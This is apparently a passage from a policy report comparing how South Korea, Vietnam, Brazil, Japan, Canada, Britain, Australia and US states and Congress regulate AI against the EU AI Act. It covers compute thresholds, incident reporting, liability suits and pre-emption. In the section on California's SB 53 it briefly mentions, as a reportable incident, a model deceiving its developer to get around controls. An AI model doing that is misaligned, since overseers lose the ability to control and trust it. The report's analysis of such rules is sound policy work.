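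Injury statistics will not work for the gravest frontier risks, because data from a catastrophe would come too late to be useful. Researchers could instead compare countries that have EU-style rules with similar countries that don't, recording whether developers supplied their safety tests, how soon they reported incidents, which safeguards they switched on in each country, and how long they delayed or withheld their models there. Developers and regulators hold most of this information, and a country that copies the EU's rules could require them to publish it from the first day.

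## What countries outside the EU have enacted for AI

Whether other countries are copying the EU's AI rules depends on what counts as copying and on the date of the evidence. Writing after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Anda Bologa of CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, apart from two laws in Peru that looked hard to enforce. Canada's bill had already lapsed when she wrote. South Korea's AI law has since come into force, as has one in Vietnam, which she does not mention.

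Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, separates governments that have or are drafting a single "horizontal" AI law for all sectors from those that adapt each sector's rules. Park puts the EU, South Korea, Vietnam, Peru, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico in the first group, and the United Kingdom, Japan, China, India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the second. South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil have borrowed mostly from the AI Act rather than the EU's other rules, and more from the Act's rules for high-risk uses than from its chapter on general-purpose models.

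Norway is going further than any of them by incorporating the AI Act itself. But it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt most single-market law by treaty, so it is poor evidence of what countries with a free choice would do.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* reports that it had overwhelming support from both sides despite the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The Act has applied since 22 January 2026, well ahead of the EU's postponed high-risk duties. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes an early amendment that, among other changes, enlarged the national AI committee and added a definition of training data.

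Most of the duties concern "high-impact AI". CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including nuclear plants, drinking water, medical devices, loans, hiring and school assessment, and the government can add others by decree. AI used in one of these areas is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights.

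Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* how the Ministry of Science and ICT interprets this in its non-binding guidelines. An AI system is generally not high-impact if a person with the authority to decide actually reviews its output and makes the final decision, although some sectors have other tests. The applicant-ranking software from the earlier examples could therefore fall outside the Korean rules if a manager read every application. In the EU it would probably remain high-risk, because it profiles people.

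Under the Korean Act, a company with a high-impact system must manage its risks, explain its results where technically feasible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records for five years. The company does not need an outside assessor. The Act bans no type of AI outright, as the law firm Shin & Kim points out. The January 2026 guidelines call for, among other things, a document on all the safety measures, which the ministry can demand. This goes beyond CEPA's description of the duties as little more than filing a risk review, with no thick technical dossier.

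Park's main criticism is that Korea's Act protects the wrong people. The EU's Act distinguishes providers from deployers and aims to protect anyone a system affects. Korea's Act has a single category of "AI business operator", which owes most of its duties to "users", and the ministry's detailed rules treat deployers as users. On this reading, a developer of hiring software must protect the employer that buys it, while a rejected applicant must rely on an impact assessment that companies need only "make efforts" to carry out. Park is not neutral, since he advised the ministry in 2021 not to follow the EU and has campaigned for amendments since. But the presidential council on AI has also told the ministry to prepare amendments.

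Older laws still apply alongside the Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists South Korea's data protection, network and product liability laws among the rules relevant to AI companies.

### The Korean threshold and the invented model

The Act also has safety duties for frontier models, which apply only if a model took at least 10^26 operations to train, is state of the art, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

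The invented model from the earlier examples, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's threshold but reaches only 36% of South Korea's, so its developer would have safety duties in the EU and none of these duties in South Korea. To reach the Korean threshold with the same 400 billion parameters, the developer would have to train the model on this many tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13

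That is about 42 trillion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion the model used. The model would still have to meet the other two tests. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the EU threshold, whereas the Korean government would have to change its decree first.

The three tests avoid one fault of a fixed compute threshold, because a model is no longer covered once it stops being state of the art, however much compute it took to train.

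According to Asia Business Daily, the Korean threshold reflects an American national security memorandum, and the Korean government said in September 2025 that no model anywhere had reached it. That was doubtful even then, because Epoch AI had already counted one model that had. The statement also can't be relied on for the models of late 2026.

For the models it covers, the Korean regime is in some respects stricter than the EU's. The developer must update its list of risks every quarter and have the risks assessed by a group independent of its development, business and marketing teams. It has 24 hours to report a safety incident, compared with two to 15 days under the EU's Code of Practice. However, the Act defines a developer as a company that develops *and provides* AI, so it probably doesn't cover a model that the company never provides to anyone else. Critics say the EU's rules have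 much the same gap.

South Korea's sanctions are far weaker than the EU's, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. A large developer would worry more about the ministry's power to order it to suspend a service. Foreign companies above certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in the country, must appoint a local representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to deal with the rules before entering the market.

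The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government also will not open investigations during that period and may extend it. Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders. The first fines could therefore come in late January 2027 at the earliest, and there is no real enforcement record yet.

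### Vietnam's list of high-risk systems

Vietnam adopted its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Its procedures resemble the EU's more closely than South Korea's do. Mondaq's *A Closer Look At Vietnam's New AI Law* describes the law's three levels of risk. High-risk systems could seriously harm people or the state, medium-risk ones could mislead users who do not realise they are dealing with AI, and the rest are low-risk.

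According to Dang and Le's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system*, the provider of a high-risk system must make the classification itself, notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal and obtain a conformity assessment, all before anyone uses the system. A registered or recognised body must certify some systems, and the provider may assess the others. A major change to the model, its data or its purpose can require a new assessment. Most of these steps resemble what EU product safety rules require of the talking teddy bear's manufacturer.

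Vietnam's prime minister decides which systems are high-risk. His Decision 33, in force since 15 August 2026, lists nearly 50 systems in six sectors. According to Mondaq's *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List Of High-Risk AI Systems*, transport accounts for 31 categories, while healthcare has only surgical systems and robots. The list has a section on ethnic and religious affairs but none on employment, so hiring software is not high-risk. Many entries apply only when no person meaningfully reviews the AI's output, which resembles the Korean test.

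The strictest duties apply only to systems on this list, so a frontier model is not high-risk merely because of what it can do. Most listed systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply. Those in healthcare, education and finance that were operating before 15 August have until 1 September 2027.

Published accounts conflict on whether liability for damage under Vietnam's AI law depends on fault. Mondaq reports strict liability for high-risk systems, even if the provider has complied with every rule. *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) cites the head of an AI compliance company who calls liability under the law fault-based. Both could be right if high-risk systems have a special rule, but confirming this would require checking the Vietnamese text. *Vietnam’s Multi-layered AI Development Framework* (Nguyen, 2026) adds that consumer, e-commerce, data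 protection and cybersecurity law may also apply.

Vietnam's prohibitions are broader and vaguer than the EU's. They cover using AI for unlawful purposes and spreading forged material that threatens national security or public order. Le quotes two lawyers who consider the breadth intentional and expect it to give local authorities extensive powers. Vietnam is a one-party state, so rules that resemble the EU's could also help the government control speech.

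### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil has not yet enacted a general AI law, though it often appears on lists of countries that follow the EU. The Senate passed bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial* reports that the bill would ban systems that facilitate child sexual abuse and would bar public authorities from some ranking of people by their social behaviour. Its high-risk list includes recruitment, access to education, water and electricity supply, medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles.

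Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) describes the bill's risk tiers as similar in logic to the EU's. The bill also gives individuals rights, including the right to an explanation of automated decisions. A job applicant rejected by an automated system could therefore demand an explanation from the company without waiting for a regulator to act.

Party groups in Brazil's Senate agreed to remove platforms' content recommendation and distribution systems from the bill's high-risk list to get it passed. This spared the largest platforms the strictest duties for the AI that most Brazilians encounter every day.

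The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has repeatedly postponed its vote:

- In late May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, expected a committee report on 9 June and hoped for progress by the end of that month, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*.
- On 9 June he put off the vote to seek an agreement with the Senate, as Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported.
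- In July Congress deferred it until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).
- On 11 November the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, still called regulation "the great challenge" in Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026).

Brazilian news outlets had reported no vote on the AI bill by 3 December, when the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets, according to Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026). Ribeiro said in November that lawmakers had no established models to guide them, although the bill has EU-style risk tiers. His committee will probably change the Senate's text, so the final law may differ from it.

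Brazil's consumer law may already help people injured by a chatbot. The consumer code of 1990 makes suppliers liable without fault for defective services as well as products, so a court would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June a Chamber committee approved another bill on the rights of AI consumers, including human review of automated decisions.

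### Japan's promotion law and Canada's lapsed bill

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that places few binding obligations on companies. Park describes it as soft law, which relies on government guidance, cooperation and international norms instead of regulation and penalties.

Japan's older laws leave a gap for chatbots. Its product liability law, modelled on the EU's 1985 directive, covers movable goods, so it can apply to a robot with faulty software but probably not to a chatbot subscription. A patient in Osaka who followed the same bad advice as the woman in Lyon would probably have to prove negligence.

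Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which expired when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. Accounts that cite the bill as evidence that Canada is moving towards the EU's approach are out of date.

Canada's bill did not pass, but it influenced South Korea's AI law. Park traces that law's central term, "high-impact AI", to the Canadian bill. Korean legislators adopted the term in place of "high-risk AI" while merging 19 separate bills.

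### Britain and Australia without an AI act

Britain and Australia come closest to testing the other layers without an AI act. In a 2023 white paper that Park quotes, the British government chose to regulate the outcomes of particular applications rather than assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. Australia considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing law.

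If the woman in Lyon had lived in Sydney, she could have used the Australian Consumer Law, which expressly counts computer software as goods and whose product liability rules are based on the EU's 1985 directive. In Manchester she would have relied on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the same directive into British law, though it is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied over the internet. Neither country has the disclosure rules and presumptions that the EU added in 2024, so she would find it harder to prove a defect there than in France.

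Consumer authorities in Australia and Britain can act against an AI company's sales practices. The Australian authority sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had misled roughly 2.7 million subscribers by not telling them about a cheaper plan without its AI assistant. The British authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair practices, more than the 6% limit the European Commission has proposed for its own fines.

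Online safety law covers some chatbots. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, applies to search services and to services on which users share content. It may therefore cover a chatbot that searches the web but not one that answers only from its training, much as with ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. Australian industry codes cover what chatbots say to users, and since March 2026 they have required companion chatbots to protect children from sexual and self-harm material.

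For frontier AI, both countries leave most of what the EU's Article 55 covers to voluntary action. The developer of the invented model would have no general statutory duty to notify either government of its training run, test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or report a near miss. If thieves copied the model's parameters, data protection law would require a report only if the theft also involved personal data. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release, but only with the developers' agreement.

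The gap is smaller in practice while developers do this work for the EU anyway. But Britain then relies on the company's choice, as Brazil might, with no power to demand the test results and few means to keep the safer version on sale.

| Jurisdiction | AI-specific product-style rules | Consumer and liability law applied to AI | Platform rules applied to AI | Duties specific to frontier models | Enforcer |
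|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force for high-impact uses; labels for generative AI | Product liability and data protection law | Network law | From 10^26 operations, with two further tests | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Vietnam | In force, with conformity assessment for listed uses; main deadlines in 2027 | Consumer law may apply; accounts of AI liability conflict | E-commerce and cybersecurity law may apply | None in the high-risk list | Ministry of Science and Technology |
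| Brazil | Senate bill only | Consumer code covers products and services; a bill on AI consumers is pending | Court rulings and child protection law | None in force | Consumer and data protection authorities; the AI bill provides for a competent authority |
| Japan | Promotion law without penalties | Product liability for movable goods; general consumer law | Content removal rules for large platforms | None in the promotion law | Government guidance under the promotion law |
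| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | General consumer and liability law | Online harms bill also lapsed in January 2025 | None from the lapsed bill | Existing consumer, competition and privacy authorities |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Product liability, uncertain for software; consumer law with large fines | Online Safety Act, for search and shared content | None; voluntary testing | Competition, communications and data protection regulators |
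| Australia | No general AI law | Product liability, including software; consumer law | Online safety codes, including companion chatbots | None | Consumer and online safety regulators |

### Wording, structure and effect

Shared wording can be misleading evidence that a country copied the EU, though it is the easiest kind to find. The English text in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which is almost the EU's definition. But the EU took most of its definition from the OECD, so Vietnam's drafters could have done the same.

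Another definition in the Vietnamese law probably came from the Korean law. It describes AI as the "electronic execution" of human intellectual capabilities and lists learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and the understanding of language. The Korean law, in CSET's translation, defines AI as the "electronic implementation" of the same five abilities, in the same order. The EU's Act contains no such definition. Translation may explain some of the similarity, but the matching list suggests that the Vietnamese drafters used the Korean law as well as European sources.

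The best evidence about the drafters is for South Korea. Its government had planned an AI law since 2019, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Park recalls that the ministry's leaders asked experts for advice right after the proposal, and legislators introduced a bill in July. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* calls it the first comprehensive AI bill in the Asia-Pacific region. Park believes that the ministry chose a single law for all sectors largely to extend its authority, while activist groups and progressive lawmakers pressed for EU-style safeguards.

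*Korea's New AI Law*, from ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, disputes that the Korean law derives from EU law, partly because it has no separate duties for general-purpose AI. The Korean law does lack such duties, but its safety duties for high-compute models serve a similar purpose for the few models they cover. Park's account of the law's origins is more convincing because he took part in the debate and includes details that went against his own advice.

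Le reports that Vietnam's law draws notably on the EU's risk-based approach. A Vietnamese official instead compared it with other Asian laws, promising that it would offer more safety than South Korea's and strong development like Japan's. Brazil's risk tiers clearly resemble the EU's, but that alone does not establish where the drafters got them.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, asked South Korea not to require outside certification and to exempt minor modifications from the transparency rules. In Vietnam, it complained that companies had too little time to analyse a law drafted in three months. Bradford's account predicts that companies would push for EU-style laws, which is not what happened in either country. Learning, imitation and officials' own ambitions explain these two laws better than company pressure does.

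Similar structures can still lead to different results. Suppose an employer uses the applicant-ranking software and a manager approves its rankings without reading them. The software is high-risk in the EU and probably high-impact in South Korea, where such approval does not count as human review. It is not on Vietnam's high-risk list. Brazil's Senate bill would make it high-risk but is not yet law. The hypothetical frontier model would be subject to specific safety duties only in the EU.

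Countries outside the EU have therefore copied the AI Act's high-risk rules more than its rules for frontier models. This is awkward for supporters of the EU model as a template for governing frontier AI, because the most copied rules are the ones that deal least with catastrophic risk.

Park recommends that countries wanting a milder version of the EU's AI Act keep the roles of developers, deployers and others distinct, make the rules flexible through international standards rather than vague duties, and separate the rules for AI systems from those for products and services that use AI. Vietnam already distinguishes these roles and has begun adding international AI standards to its national ones, so it may be easier for a foreign company to work with than South Korea, even though Vietnam's prohibitions are vaguer.

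### What would show real convergence

Regulators elsewhere accepting the same documents as the EU would be better evidence that its rules serve as a template than another law with risk tiers, which would prove little. South Korea has started to do this by letting companies use a completed EU fundamental rights impact assessment for the Korean one. Its ministry is also working on procedures for recognising other frameworks. For frontier models, the equivalent would be for South Korea to accept the model report that a developer wrote for the EU's AI Office.

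If South Korea lowered its threshold to the EU's 10^25, many more models would be subject to safety duties in both places. The EU could instead raise its threshold to South Korea's 10^26, but then the invented model would not be subject to those duties in either place.

Enforcement would provide the strongest evidence of convergence. South Korea's grace period could end in January 2027, Vietnam's main deadline is in March, and the EU's postponed duties for most high-risk uses begin in December. Researchers could then compare how each market treats the same product. If authorities in Seoul, Hanoi and Paris found the same fault and the company corrected it in all three countries, the laws would be converging in practice. South Korea and the EU could also converge on later enforcement, if South Korea extended its grace period because the EU had postponed its own duties.

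## Whether the layers would work in United States law

The United States is the most important test of the EU model abroad, because many frontier developers are based there. California's attorney general can demand documents from an office in San Francisco, and a federal agency could send inspectors to a data centre in Texas. American law can therefore apply directly to training and internal use, where the EU's rules are least certain.

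### Product safety without a general rule for software

American product safety law is divided by sector. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale, including some software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for cars, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates toys and most household goods. No agency has general power to check software before release. A company can launch a chatbot without outside assessment unless the chatbot is meant for a regulated use, such as diagnosing disease.

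But American checks are sometimes stricter than European ones. Since 2008 federal law has made the main private toy standard mandatory and required independent laboratories to test children's products. The talking teddy bear would therefore always go to an outside laboratory, whereas in the EU its manufacturer may do the whole assessment itself if it follows harmonised standards.

In Europe an authority must approve each type of car before anyone sells it, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some of those cars and can order recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over the safeguards on its Autopilot system and sent out the remedy as a software update. A chatbot's developer could correct a fault in the same way.

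Americans are thus used to both self-certification and outside testing, but they have no essential requirements for AI in general. Colorado came closest to the EU's high-risk rules with a 2024 law on AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version based on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements. The retreat shows how hard it is politically to keep such a law, but we don't know whether the law would have survived in court.

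A copy of the AI Act's text would also lose some of its meaning in an American court. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the EU's Court of Justice interprets a law in light of its declared purpose, so the recitals carry great weight. American judges often treat comparable evidence of legislators' intent as a last resort or as irrelevant, so they might give little weight to Recital 97, which contains the AI Act's best guidance on internal use. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which would weaken any American equivalent of the Commission's guidelines. Congress would have to put much of what the EU left to recitals and guidance into the law's articles.

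### Consumer protection by agencies and attorneys general

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair business practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The deception test closely resembles EU consumer law. The unfairness test is in some ways broader, because it can cover injury that does not come from a purchase the consumer would otherwise have refused.

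State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patient records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. He alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to disclose more about its products' limits, much as DeepSeek did in Italy. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over harm to children.

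The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to fine companies and win refunds for consumers. It can fine a company that breaks an earlier settlement, but usually not one that breaches the general ban for the first time. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of winning refunds in court. The United States therefore has little need to copy the wording of EU consumer law, but fines based on turnover, like those the Commission has proposed, would give the FTC much more power over a large developer.

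### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

Product liability is mostly state law in the United States, and people have already used it to sue over chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

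In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google remained in the case partly because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied a component of the app. A similar EU rule lets a victim sue the developer of a model inside someone else's app.

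Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. No appeal court therefore reviewed Conway's ruling, and a trial judge's early decision does not bind other courts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. Seven more suits against the company followed that November. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and argued that he had misused the service.

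An older case favours the developers. In 1991 a federal appeal court in California considered a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and the EU's Court of Justice later ruled similarly on the newspaper's horseradish advice. But the American judges suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

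If the woman in Lyon had lived in Fresno, her lawyers could have demanded the company's test results and questioned its engineers under oath, under procedures much broader than the disclosure rules in the EU's new directive. Her lawyers might have worked for a share of any money she won, and a jury could have added punitive damages. But she would have had no general presumption of defect to help her with a technically complex product. The chatbot's terms might also have required her to use private arbitration and barred her from joining a class action. American courts generally uphold such clauses, while EU law lists some compulsory arbitration terms as potentially unfair.

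Congress may also extend liability to cases like the July attack on Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Hugging Face has no such claim under the EU's product liability directive.

### Why a close copy of the Digital Services Act would fail

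Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The EU also protects services that host users' posts, but a host can lose that protection if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. Section 230 generally has no such condition.

Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model writes the answer. A chatbot that only quotes a website has a better claim to protection than one that composes advice. Character Technologies did not invoke Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

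The First Amendment is a harder obstacle, since Congress can amend Section 230 but cannot override the Constitution. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice and arrangement of users' posts as a form of expression. That year a federal appeals court also found parts of two California laws probably unconstitutional because they made companies express opinions about controversial speech. One law required companies to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material online, and the other required large social networks to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

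Those duties closely resemble the yearly cycle of the Digital Services Act. An American version that required OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's effect on elections would probably face the same objection, at least where it covered lawful answers.

Narrower rules have a better chance of working in United States law. A 2025 federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a victim's request. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. Both laws address a specific danger, and neither requires a company to judge its own effect on public debate.

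A developer might also invoke the First Amendment against a duty to publish its safety plans. Its case would be weaker, because courts more readily accept laws that make a company state facts about its own product than laws that make it give opinions about what its users say.

### The state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have approved laws aimed specifically at frontier AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). It has applied since January 2026.

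SB 53 is partly entity-based regulation because its thresholds depend on the company as well as the model. It covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The fullest duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The AI Act does not explicitly require such summaries.

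New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a 2026 amendment brought it closer to California's SB 53 by adopting the same revenue test and cutting the penalties by 90%. The two laws still differ in important ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, points to New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (California allows 15 days) and to a new office in the state's financial regulator that can write detailed rules.

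Illinois's SB 315 requires independent third-party assessment. California and New York considered similar requirements but dropped them amid industry opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Both now ask developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. On this point Illinois is stricter than both the AI Act, which allows internal evaluation, and the Code of Practice, which lets signatories do without outside evaluators in some cases.

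The table compares the EU's rules with the two state laws and with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026.

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duties | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | As in California | 10^26 operations; further duties depend on revenue and AI spending |
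| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit for large developers; continuous assessment for the largest |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

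California's threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as South Korea's, so the hypothetical model from the earlier examples, at 3.6 × 10^25, is again below it. Its developer would have full duties under EU law but none under SB 53. California also counts later fine-tuning, but the developer would have to add 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly 1.8 times the original training run, before the law covered the model. California's legislature would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

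CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 15 trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably too few. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can only estimate it. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. California's cap of $1 million per violation is less than half an hour's turnover for the same company. Even at one dollar to the euro, California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum. Much will depend on how courts count violations, for instance whether a company that ignores its own framework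 for a month has committed one violation or thirty.

A published framework can also have consequences outside SB 53. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, consumer authorities could act against it for deception, and an injured person's lawyers could show the framework to a jury.

SB 53's incident reporting rules leave out some serious breaches that injure nobody. The law counts a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its parameters, as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the company might have had nothing to report to California unless a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code calls for a report on a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt.

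### Borrowing from the EU, or from the companies

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments on frontier AI: six American state bills, the EU's Code, the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of at least part of the framework. CSIS attributes these similarities to "coevolution" and thinks the Brussels effect is probably not the cause. Laura Caroli, who worked on the report, had helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, so she had no obvious motive to play down the EU's influence.

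The dates support her. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the threshold of 10^26 operations that most of the state bills adopted. The EU's Code did not appear until July 2025. CSIS also cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' existing frameworks largely matched the Code.

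Many of the same people worked on AI rules in both California and the EU. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned. The same few companies lobbied legislators in both places.

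Some of the American proposals also went further than the EU. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS was told that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. This suggests that California was not merely following the EU.

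Company practice therefore looks like the main common source, but the EU also contributed. It wrote risk assessment for the most capable models into binding law in 2024, a year before California did, and could serve as evidence that such duties were possible, as it did in Brazil. California could also have borrowed from the Code in the two months between the Code and SB 53. Both use a 15-day deadline for some incidents, but that period is so common that the match is weak evidence of borrowing.

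The state laws and the Code also agree less than a list of their shared measures suggests. The state laws concentrate on catastrophes, generally more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The EU is weaker on publication. Under the Code, signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it. If legislators mostly wrote down what companies already did, the laws may change little until a company wants to do less. CSIS itself calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator, and cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological terrorism.

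### Congress after the November election

The future of the state laws depends on federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.

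In February 2026 White House staff told Utah state senators that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law. None of these federal steps is a statute, and an executive order cannot repeal a state's law.

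The administration has been more willing to intervene when a model worries it. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find software flaws, and the White House then briefly considered requiring a review before release. It settled in June for a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access, CSIS reports. That month the government also used export controls to block people who were not American citizens from accessing two Anthropic models. The federal government can therefore restrict a frontier model quickly on national security grounds, without any of the procedures in the EU's layered approach.

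The FRONTIER Act would create a more regular system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Every developer that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it deploys a new one, and must report critical incidents.
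- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework that covers internal use, and undergo a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the developer must hire a licensed verification organisation, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

The verifier would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An outsider would assess the result, whereas under the EU's Code a company justifies its own risk limit to the AI Office. But the standard is so loose that two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how much scientific progress is worth a small chance of 50 deaths.

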